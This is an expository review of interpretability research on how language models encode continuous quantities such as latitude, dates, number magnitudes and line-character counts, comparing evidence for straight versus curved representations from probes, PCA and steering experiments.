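# When Language Models Encode Continuous Quantities on Lines and When on Curves

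## What it means to encode a quantity on a line or on a curve

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. It turns each piece into a long list of numbers, called activations, which encode what the model has computed about the text. This information can be a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the text is in French, or a quantity, such as a city's latitude, a song's release date, or the number of characters since the last line break. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what activations mean, want to know how a model lays out such quantities.

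In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran place names through Meta's Llama-2 models and recovered latitude and longitude from weighted sums of the activations. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, and found the running character count encoded on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. The simplest interpretation is that latitude is encoded as a position along a straight line and the character count as a position along a curve, but the evidence for the curve is much more direct. Explaining why requires some definitions.

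### The basic terms

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer carries one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it, and researchers call the running sum the **residual stream**. In the largest Llama-2 model, the vector has 8,192 entries. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for the location of Los Angeles in the vector for the last token of the city's name.

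A **linear probe** is a linear regression that predicts a quantity from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on some examples and test them on others. The usual score, **R²**, is the share of the quantity's variance that the probe predicts, so a perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that guesses the average latitude for every city scores 0. Gurnee and Tegmark reached 0.91 for places around the world, while Gurnee and colleagues scored higher, 0.985, for the character count, which lies on a twisting curve.

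**Principal component analysis** (PCA) finds the orthogonal axes along which a cloud of points varies most and orders them by the variance they capture. For example, people's heights and arm spans rise together, so the first principal component follows overall size and captures nearly all the variance. The second captures the small differences in arm span relative to height.

**Cosine similarity** is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, and so do (1, 0) and (10, 10), because the lengths of the vectors don't affect it.

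Length also matters little inside the model. Before a layer reads the residual stream, **layer normalisation** rescales the vector to a standard size, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) become the same input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this may lead a model to store information in directions, which rescaling does not change.

The last term is **superposition**, which means representing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that partly interfere. Three directions can share a plane at 120 degrees to one another, but a reading along one of them also picks up −0.5 times the value on each of the others. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m features are active at a time, a number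 of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to read all m features approximately. Because this number grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for a fixed k.

### Three claims in one phrase

Researchers can mean different things when they write that a model "linearly represents" something. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three meanings for yes-or-no concepts such as male and female: the difference between the vectors for paired words ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") may point in the same direction for every pair, a linear probe may measure the concept, or adding a fixed vector may switch it. They also proved that a suitably chosen inner product, the operation that defines angles and lengths, unifies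 these meanings. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) object that the proof covers only the model's final layer, whereas much of the probing literature concerns intermediate layers.

The claims also need restating for quantities, because a yes-or-no concept has only two values, and two points always lie on a line. Bending can appear only when there are three or more values.

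*Linear decodability* is the claim that a linear probe recovers the quantity well, whatever the shape of the encoding. A *straight encoding* is one in which the average activations for successive values lie close to one straight line. Researchers use averages because any single activation also carries other information about its context. The remaining claim, *control*, is that moving activations along one direction changes the value the model uses. Moving the vector for "Oslo" in this way would make the model answer as if the city were further south. Lee and colleagues would add that any such claim holds for one model, one layer, one definition of the feature and one set of texts. For example, a model could well encode the years since 1950 on a nearly straight line but the last three thousand years on a curve.

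A semicircle is enough to pull decodability and straightness apart. Let a quantity z run from −1 to 1, and suppose a model places each value at the point

$$\left(z,\ \sqrt{1-z^2}\right).$$

A probe that gives weight 1 to the first coordinate and weight 0 to the second returns z exactly, with an R² of 1, even though the encoding is curved. The values −1, 0 and 1 sit at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the midpoint of the outer two is (0, 0), one unit from the point that encodes 0. PCA shows this curvature only modestly. When z is evenly spread, the first component captures about 87% of the variance and the second captures the remaining 13%.

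This example uses exactly the spacing along the arc that the probe needs, but a linear probe also scores well when the values are spaced evenly along the arc, like degrees on a protractor. The best linear probe then has an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986, so a score that high cannot rule out a semicircle. The score for character counts is nearly the same, but that is a coincidence, and the character-count curve is not a semicircle.

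Control can fail even when the information is present, and the simplest reason is that later computation doesn't use it. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this point about their own probes, and Lee and colleagues distinguish more generally between forming a representation and using it. A probe can test whether a representation has formed, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

The shape also matters when we push an activation along the probe's direction. Suppose it starts on the semicircle at (−1, 0) and we push it right, towards (1, 0). The probe's output rises steadily from −1 to 1, but the activation leaves the curve and crosses the inside of the semicircle, where no average activation lies. If the next layer reads a normalised copy, (−0.5, 0) and (−0.1, 0) both become (−1, 0). That layer's input therefore stays the same until the activation passes the origin, when the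 value jumps from one end of the range to the other. A component that reads the first coordinate without normalisation would receive a smoothly changing value. So whether the push works depends on how the model reads the quantity, which a probe's score doesn't measure.

Even when a model encodes a value along a perfectly straight line, the direction used to read the value can differ from the direction used to change it. Suppose a model stores latitude along (1, 0) and population along (1, 1). A probe for latitude that ignores population can use the weights (1, −1), which give 1 on the latitude direction and 0 on the population direction. But adding (1, −1) to an activation raises latitude by two and lowers population by one, because (1, −1) equals twice (1, 0) minus (1, 1). Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a displacement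 are both stored as lists of the same length, but they change differently when the coordinates change, and equating them requires first choosing an inner product.

Some researchers use "linear" in a sense that a curve can satisfy. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposed calling a representation linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector scales its intensity. A feature can meet both conditions without being one-dimensional. Each point on a curve then marks a ray from the origin, with the angle of the ray giving the feature's value and the distance along it giving the feature's strength. The circles that *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found for the days of the week can therefore qualify as linear. A latitude stored as an amount along one direction fits the definition less well, because doubling the vector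 for 30 degrees would produce 60 degrees instead of a stronger 30. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) raises this problem for features that encode a value instead of a presence, such as city coordinates, but does not resolve it. Using "straight" for the shape and "linearly decodable" for the probe result helps avoid the ambiguity.

### Curves, surfaces and their dimensions

A **feature manifold** is the curve or surface that the activations trace as the quantity varies. Its **intrinsic dimension** is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its **extrinsic dimension** is the number of dimensions of the subspace it spans. A coiled spring has intrinsic dimension 1, since the distance along it from one end locates any point, and extrinsic dimension 3. For a straight encoding of a single quantity, both dimensions are 1.

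In practice, the extrinsic dimension depends on how much variance researchers decide is enough. They average the activations for each value, run PCA on the averages and count the components needed to capture that much variance. With a threshold of 85%, they would report the semicircle above as one-dimensional. Olah warned that when the first few components give a clean picture, it is tempting to dismiss the rest as noise, though they may be what keeps the points at the right distances from one another. For example, the days of the week form a circle in two principal components, but when Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted a third for the model Mistral 7B in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, the circle also weaved up and down.

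The same paper, by Modell and colleagues, describes how a quantity corresponds to its manifold. It defines a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For the years of the twentieth century, the set is the interval from 1900 to 1999 and the distance is the number of years between two dates. For days of the year, the distance is measured the shorter way around the calendar, so 31 December is next to 1 January. A feature that can only be present or absent is a set with a single value.

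They then write the activation for an input x as a sum over the features present in it:

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x).$$

Here ρ is a positive number that gives the feature's strength, and v is a vector of length 1 that gives its direction. In the older picture, each feature has one fixed direction. Modell and colleagues let the direction vary with the feature's value. Under their *continuous correspondence hypothesis*, a continuous, one-to-one map φ takes each value z to a direction φ(z) on the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1.

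These two conditions fix the topology of the encoding, meaning the properties that survive stretching and bending. Because the map is continuous, nearby values get nearby directions and the curve has no gaps. Because it is one-to-one, no two values share a direction, so the curve never crosses itself and closes into a loop only if the values do. If the set of values is also closed and bounded, the inverse map is continuous too, which makes the map a homeomorphism, and neighbouring points on the curve stand for neighbouring values. Under the hypothesis, the twentieth century must therefore appear as an open curve with two ends, and the calendar year as a closed loop.

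The evidence is encouraging for the few features tested. One test, on years in GPT2-small, an early OpenAI model, joined each activation to its nearest neighbours and measured each year's distance from 1900 along the resulting network. The order along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years lay further apart than early ones. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which doesn't constrain distances. The test requires someone to guess a sensible metric space beforehand, which is easy for years and much harder for, say, emotions.

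The hypothesis also leaves open how much the curve bends. A sphere contains no straight segments, so a straight encoding, once normalised, becomes an arc of a great circle, the least curved path on the sphere. An interval could also become a curve that winds through six dimensions of the sphere. The hypothesis allows both, as long as the curve has no gaps or crossings. Modell and colleagues add a second hypothesis, that the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on the distance between them. This makes lengths along the curve proportional to differences in value, but it does not determine how much the curve bends, because a curve can bend more without changing length.

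Whether an encoding is exactly straight depends less on the choice of coordinates than how much it bends. As Yao and colleagues point out, an invertible linear change of coordinates never turns a curve into a line or a line into a curve, but it does change angles and lengths. Squashing the semicircle to a tenth of its height, for example, produces a shallow arc that most people would call nearly straight. Real encodings are never exactly straight, so any comparison of how much they bend depends on the geometry in which someone measures it.

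Latitude and the character count could therefore satisfy the same correspondence even if latitude lies along an almost flat arc and the character count lies on a tight coil. Topology doesn't explain this difference, so we still need to ask which properties of a quantity, a task or a body of text make the curve bend.

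## Latitude, dates and magnitudes: the evidence for near-linear encoding

The claim that language models encode continuous quantities linearly goes back largely to Gurnee and Tegmark, who probed for the locations of places and the dates of people and events. Other researchers have since extended it to birth years, populations and the sizes of numbers. Most of their evidence shows that these quantities can be decoded linearly. Some experiments also show rough control, but very few measure whether the encodings are straight.

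### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets, each with roughly 20,000 to 40,000 entries. Three cover places in the world, the United States and New York City. The other three cover historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD; songs, films and books released since 1950; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They fitted linear probes at every layer of models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. The probes' scores on held-out entries rose over roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes on larger models scored higher.

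They also trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden neurons. If a model stored location in a form that only a nonlinear function could recover, this probe would score much better than linear regression. For the largest Llama-2 model, at 60% of its depth, it hardly did:

| Dataset | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 |
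| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that models represent space and time linearly, or at least that both are linearly decodable. It supports only linear decodability, because a nonlinear probe also barely outperforms a linear one on a curve such as the semicircle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) attributes the success of linear probes to "overtones", extra waves in the vectors that a straight encoding would lack.

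A linear probe could also succeed without a map in the model, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. Suppose a model has one direction for each country, all at right angles, and stores nothing else about location. A probe for latitude can give Kenya's direction a weight of 0 and France's a weight of 46, and so on, which places every city at the latitude of its country's centre. It would score well because much of the variation in latitude is between countries.

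To test for this, they left out every place in one country, trained the probe on the rest and checked where it put the missing places. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guesses would give 50%. For the largest model, the share was 7% when the probe's training data included the country and 16% when it didn't. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data, but at the wrong distance.

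Dates held up much better when Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole centuries of historical figures, with the share rising only from 11.5% to 11.9%. A straight encoding would produce this result, but a smooth curve could too, because most of the missing centuries lie between two that the probe was trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark add that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cuts across countries and decades could still explain the results.

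Gurnee and Tegmark also tested probes that received only the largest principal components of the activations. The probes needed far fewer components to get the order of the values right than to get the values themselves right. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must convert into degrees or years. A curved encoding would produce the same pattern, because the first component of an arc puts the values in the right order but bunches them together at both ends, and later components correct the spacing. The first several components also separated different kinds of entities, such as books and songs, so this test can't show whether the encoding is straight or curved.

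Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that the model uses the information by searching for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model tracked release dates with a correlation of 0.77. When they fixed its activation at various values and prompted the model with a title, its creator and the words "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed with the activation. Setting one location neuron to zero worsened predictions about tropical climates the most, and zeroing another worsened predictions most where the next word was "Europe". These experiments suggest that single neurons can influence the model's predictions, but Gurnee and Tegmark did not push activations along the probe's own direction.

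### Replications and corrections

Later work mostly confirms that location is linearly decodable. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an R² of 0.988 for both the latitude and the longitude of held-out Manhattan intersections. The same kind of probe reached 0.534 and 0.474 on a randomly initialised network, so without such a baseline, a moderate R² is weak evidence that a network has learned location.

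*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison of linear and nonlinear probes on models that process images, and found no significant gain from nonlinear probes for any of them. But in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), nonlinear probes were more accurate at recovering positions that models had learned from descriptions of local surroundings. So locations can often be decoded linearly, but not always.

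Longitude, unlike latitude, wraps around. 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are two degrees apart, but a straight encoding would put them at opposite ends. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and found signs that they may represent longitude as a loop. An ordinary probe could easily fail to detect a loop, since few well-known places lie near the 180th meridian.

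*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about what the probes pick up by examining static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context. The vectors for eastern place names are similar to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while western place names are similar to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". Individual words track a place's latitude or longitude with correlations of up to 0.45, although none of them refers to a coordinate, and a probe can add up many such associations. Removing the directions that country names span also reduces the probe's performance more than removing directions for comparable random words, which fits the worry about countries. A probe can therefore reach a high R² for latitude without a dedicated latitude direction, let alone a straight encoding.

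How models encode calendar years can depend on the layer. *The Other Mind* (2025) examined ten models and found that early layers mostly reflected the difference between the logarithms of two years, as if the years were ordinary numbers. In deeper layers, distances from a reference time became important. The logarithmic pattern weakened in the Qwen models as this second pattern emerged, while the two coexisted in the Llama models. A claim that "years are linear" would need to specify the layer and the kind of distance.

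### Moving the answer along one direction

A more direct test of control is to push activations along one direction and see how the model's answer changes. Heinzerling and Inui did this for birth years, populations and similar attributes in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). They asked Llama 2 models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?", using 1,000 well-known people or places for each attribute. They then looked for directions that predict the model's answers, whether or not those answers are true.

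They used partial least squares (PLS), which resembles PCA but selects directions that vary together with the answers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, R² was at least 0.79 for birth year, death year, population, latitude and longitude, but only 0.43 for elevation. Across their models, two to six dimensions were generally enough to reach 95% of the best score, whereas probes on principal components needed 50 to 100.

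A quantity can be encoded on a straight line even if predicting it takes more than one PLS direction. If birth year lies on a line but famous scientists in the sample tend to have been born earlier than famous athletes, the first PLS direction will mix birth year with profession. Further directions can then subtract the part that reflects profession. Needing only a few directions is therefore compatible with a line, a gentle curve or a line among correlated features.

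Heinzerling and Inui next added multiples of a single PLS direction to the activations around the entity's name, in five neighbouring layers, and asked the question again. The unedited model correctly gave Popper's birth year as 1902. Small edits along the leading PLS direction didn't change the answer, and larger ones changed it to 1929, 1932 and finally 1941. Edits in the opposite direction changed it to 1887 and 1882, then abruptly to 1619, then to 1888 and 1815. The rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer was 0.91 for the leading direction and 0.98 for the fifth, so the direction that best predicts an answer isn't necessarily the best one for controlling it.

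Across 100 people or places that the PLS fit had not used, the average rank correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.90 for the year when a person started working, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. These figures support a limited form of control, in which a larger push usually produces a larger answer but equal pushes don't produce equal changes. For the German town of Zittau, the model's answer jumped from 40,000 to numbers such as 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that activation space appears to be monotonic along this direction, but not linear.

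Their formal definition of a monotonic representation is stricter than this test because it requires the difference between any two entities' vectors to lie along the same direction, which would make the encoding exactly straight. The experiment only checks whether the answers come out in the right order, and a component that reads one coordinate of a curve can also produce that order.

The pushes also changed answers to other questions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, pushing along the birth-year direction shifted the year of death with a rank correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, because people born later usually die later. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted attribute and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that different attributes may share a direction for "small" and "large", which the model converts into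 a year or a population depending on the question. A push that changes Popper's birth year may therefore act on something much more general than birth year.

### The sizes of numbers

A number's value is given in the text, so the model doesn't need to recall it. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave two Llama-2 models and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number and found high R² scores in every layer. A nonlinear probe was not clearly better.

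These scores are less impressive than they look, because a probe that only counted digits and guessed the average logarithm for each length would already reach an R² of about 0.99. The dataset contains equally many numbers of each length, and the standard deviation of their base-10 logarithms is about 2.6 between lengths but only about 0.26 within a length. The probes on an early layer of Llama-2 7B behaved somewhat like such a digit counter, giving similar predictions for numbers of the same length. Probes on intermediate layers did better, but in every layer the probes came within 1% of the true number less than half the time.

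Zhu and colleagues then tested whether they could control Mistral 7B's answers to four-digit additions. They shifted the activations in six consecutive layers along the probe's direction for the answer, and counted a success whenever the model gave a larger answer than before. With the best choice of layers, the intervention succeeded 73% of the time. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515. This supports control over whether the answer increases, but the test set no target for the size of the increase.

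Although a linear probe can decode a number's whole value, another experiment suggests that the model adds using separate digits. At the third digit of 5678, a probe can read the value of the digits so far, 567. Zhu and colleagues replaced the activation at that digit with the activation from a run in which the number was 9999. If the model used the value so far, the answer to 5678 + 1234 should have changed by thousands. It rose by only 20, as if the 7 had become a 9.

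Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested whether one probe can recover a number's magnitude from different notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². On synthetic questions that mix the two, a linear probe on Mistral 7B predicted the number's logarithm with an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3% in the number itself. On numbers in scientific papers from arXiv, the R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, such as measurements and labels, and that a model may encode numbers with different roles in different subspaces.

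Even within the synthetic data, a probe trained on one notation transferred poorly to the other, with R² scores of 0.56 and 0.34. The high score for the mixed data shows that a single linear probe can predict values in both notations, but it does not show that the model places them on the same line. For example, a model could encode ordinary numbers along (1, 0) and scientific notation along (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) would then predict both perfectly, even though the lines are perpendicular, and a probe trained on only one notation could fail completely on the other.

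The models also failed to use much of this information. When Yuchi and colleagues asked Mistral 7B which of two numbers in different notations was larger, it answered at chance (50%), but a linear classifier picked the larger number from its activations 96% of the time. Fine-tuning seven models to give the right answer raised their average accuracy to 91.6%. Also training their activations to make the comparison easier to decode raised it to 94.8%. This links better decodability to better answers, but it doesn't test whether the decoded direction controls the answers, because fine-tuning changes much more than that direction.

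### The dispute over spacing

Researchers also disagree about whether models space numbers evenly or logarithmically. A straight encoding can have either spacing. A slide rule, for example, is straight, but 1 is as far from 10 on it as 10 is from 100. Logarithmic spacing could be efficient because small numbers are much more common in text than large ones.

Zhu and colleagues report that they predicted the logarithm of the value in all their experiments, because the raw values cover too wide a range. The word "linearly" in their title refers to how a probe reads the value, so their results are compatible with logarithmic spacing. However, Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, presents their work as the main case for even spacing and writes that linear targets worked best for their probes.

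In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the spacing more directly. They gave six models short patterns in which each number equals itself, and saved the activations at the last equals sign. They projected these activations onto one dimension and averaged the positions of numbers near successive powers of ten. Their scaling index β measures the ratio of each step between these averages to the step before it. Evenly spaced numbers give a β of 10, because the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the step from 10 to 100. Logarithmic spacing gives a β of 1, and a β below 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic.

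They projected the activations in two ways, with PCA and with PLS. PCA doesn't know the values of the numbers, while they fitted PLS to predict those values. The results differ considerably:

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

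With PCA, the spacing in all six models is much closer to logarithmic than to even. With PLS, it ranges from nearly logarithmic to spacing that widens as the values increase, though the estimate for Mistral is very uncertain (standard deviation 8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer PCA because PLS can distort the spacing to match the values it is fitted to predict.

If the averages lay on a straight line, projecting them onto any direction not perpendicular to it would preserve their relative spacing, so both methods would give the same β. They give different values, though the comparison isn't perfect, because the table takes the best layer for each method and random variation also moves the averages. Still, the two results for GPT-2 Large come from adjacent layers and differ by a factor of two. Together with the fact that the first principal component captured only 31% to 60% of the variance,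 this suggests that the number line bends or that other features vary with the size of the number.

One such feature is length, since larger numbers take up more tokens in many models. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random letter strings of the same lengths. The strings showed almost no order in GPT-2 Large, but in Pythia they had a rank correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, nearly the same values as for the numbers. So the apparent compression may come mostly from the length of the text, at least in Pythia.

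Cacioli, an independent researcher, ran the most systematic test of spacing, mainly on Llama-3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and registered his hypotheses in advance. He placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, averaged the activations for each number and computed the distances between all 325 pairs. The distance between 500 and 1,000 should equal the distance between 1 and 2 if spacing is logarithmic, and be 500 times as large if spacing is even.

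Logarithmic spacing fit the measured distances clearly better than even spacing. In the layers of Llama where the pattern was strongest, the rank correlation between measured and predicted distances was .93 to .96 for logarithmic spacing (R² of .83 to .88) and .51 to .69 for even spacing (R² of .14 to .32). Even spacing was not the better fit in any of the 16 later layers of either model, and the number of digits explained much less of the pattern than the logarithm did. A later test on Qwen 2.5 7B gave weaker correlations but the same ranking.

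Cacioli found the same pattern for durations and lengths, but these results are harder to interpret because the distances reflect units as well as magnitudes. The model placed equal amounts in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", further apart than different amounts in the same unit.

Cacioli's tests of whether this encoding controls the models' answers gave weak results. The registered test failed because the models were already almost perfect at comparing digits, which left little room to change their answers. A follow-up used harder comparisons, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and pushed activations along the direction a probe had learned for the logarithm of the number. In layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern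 was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The paper reports the layer 23 change as 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another, both small.

The weak effect has several possible explanations. With 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, the probe could have found many other directions that fitted equally well. Later layers might use the magnitude nonlinearly, or the model may already have done the comparison. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing activations at the numbers affected Mistral's additions strongly before layer 14 but hardly at all after layer 20. The late-layer result therefore leaves the claim of control unsupported where the distances fit best, but it doesn't show that the encoding is curved.

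The distances also do not show that the encoding is straight. Cacioli compared three models, with even spacing, logarithmic spacing and a power law between the two, and all three place the numbers on a straight line. He concedes that any smooth monotonic compression would give similar rank correlations. A curve on which distances grow at first and then level off would also do so, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances.

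To see how well a saturating curve could do, suppose the cosine similarity between two numbers is

$$e^{-\Delta^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where Δ is the difference between their logarithms as a share of the whole range, and σ is 0.2. Numbers more than half the range apart are then almost at right angles. The smallest, the middle and the largest number therefore point in three nearly perpendicular directions, which no straight encoding of this kind could fit as well as a curve through several dimensions. Yet the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, always increases with Δ, so the rank correlation with logarithmic spacing is exactly 1. If the logarithms are evenly spaced, the R² is about 0.85, right in the middle of the range that Cacioli measured for Llama.

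A curve like this would therefore pass his test as well as the real activations did. The test could also miss finer structure, such as the wave-like and helical patterns that other researchers have reported for integers. Cacioli had planned to look for periodic patterns only if all three spacing models fitted poorly, with an R² below .20. That never happened, so he didn't run the analysis.

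## Character counts, positions and integers: the evidence for rippled and helical curves

Cacioli's distances could not distinguish a straight line from a curve that levels off. By plotting the average activation for each value, which shows the shape more directly, researchers have found curves for several quantities. The best-studied case is the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Integers are more complicated, because their encoding combines a straight axis with circles.

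### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict the line breaks in such text, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that count with the usual width and judge whether the next word fits. Its input is only a sequence of token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths. To study how Haiku does this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku usually predicts the breaks correctly.

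Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, whereas a straight encoding would need only one. In the first three components the averages resemble a helix, and in the next three they twist in a more complicated way.

The cosine similarities also show the bending. Averages for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, those for counts further apart have negative similarities, and those for counts further apart still have positive ones again. This pattern, called ringing, cannot come from a straight encoding. As one point moves away from another along a straight line, the angle between them, measured at the origin, never shrinks and never exceeds 180 degrees, so their cosine similarity never rises.

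Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through *features*, which are directions in the activations that a separate network learns, with only a few active on any token. Ten features track the character count. One, for example, is active at counts of roughly 35 to 55, and another at roughly 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and for most counts two features are active. Rebuilding the averages from these ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the features. Feature dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar ranges, so the widening is probably not an artefact of one dictionary.

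The averages don't show how much individual tokens vary. To measure this variation, Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier to pick the right count out of 150, and its typical error after layer 1 was about five characters. The similarities between the classifier's weights for the 150 counts also show ringing. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity peaks become narrower and the secondary peaks become higher, so the curve bends more as the model refines its estimate.

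Sines and cosines describe the curve fairly well. They explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. Some gap is expected because a sine wave has a constant wavelength, while the bends in this curve lengthen.

The averages could partly reflect line width, because a count of 140 occurs only in text wrapped at 140 characters or more, while a count of 10 occurs at every width. Gurnee and colleagues found a few features that respond to the same counts but respond more strongly at certain widths. Wrapping all the text at one width would remove this problem but create another, because the count and the number of characters remaining would then always add up to the same total. Later studies of other models used a single width and still found a curve, which is some evidence that mixing widths doesn't cause it.

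### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activations' components in the count subspace in one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

They also replaced the count with a chosen value. Their prompt has lines of at most 50 characters and ends with the line "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku should start a new line. In three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace changed whether Haiku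 broke the line.

These replacements control the model more precisely than the pushes along a single direction that moved Karl Popper's birth year, because each has a specific target. However, each replacement moves the activation straight from one point on the curve to another, so a straight encoding in the same six dimensions could also pass the test. The interventions show that the model uses the subspace, but the evidence that the encoding bends comes from the principal components and the ringing.

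Haiku seems to encode other properties of text layout in similar ways. On large synthetic tables, probes for the row and column numbers show ringing, and their weights trace a curve like the seam of a baseball in three principal components. Token lengths, from 1 to 14 characters, form a circle that also oscillates along a third axis. The number of characters remaining in a line follows a flatter curve. The evidence for tables consists of features, probe weights and plots, and lacks the interventions that support the character count.

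### Attempts to reproduce the curve in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the curve in open-weight models. An early attempt, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, January 2026), is an unfinished draft. It announces results "contrary to the demonstration of Anthropic" but never states them, with the filler words "lala1", "lala2" and "lala3" in their place.

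A month later came a complete study, by Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which largely supports the original. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer and ran PCA on the averages from the layer where the probe did best:

| Model | Best layer | R², linear probe | Variance in first three components |
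|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The models with high probe scores show smooth curves on which the counts appear in order. Sinii and Balagansky also found features that peak at particular counts, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62. The peaks of the 20 most count-sensitive features span nearly the whole line of text. Unlike in Haiku, they report, the count is easiest to decode in later layers, and the cleanest helix usually appears in the first three components, with a less consistent pattern in the next three. In Llama, the fourth to sixth components add only 0.9% of the variance. The open models therefore also represent counts on curves, though these seem to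 bend through fewer dimensions than Haiku's.

Probe scores poorly predict how well a model breaks lines. Gemma-3-4B has the second-lowest score, yet the Gemma-3 models predict between 64% and 75% of line breaks correctly, more than Qwen3-8B (62.5%). The GPT-2 models predict only 12% to 20% correctly, and even the largest does far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m (63.8%). Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the formatting of the training text matters more here than model size.

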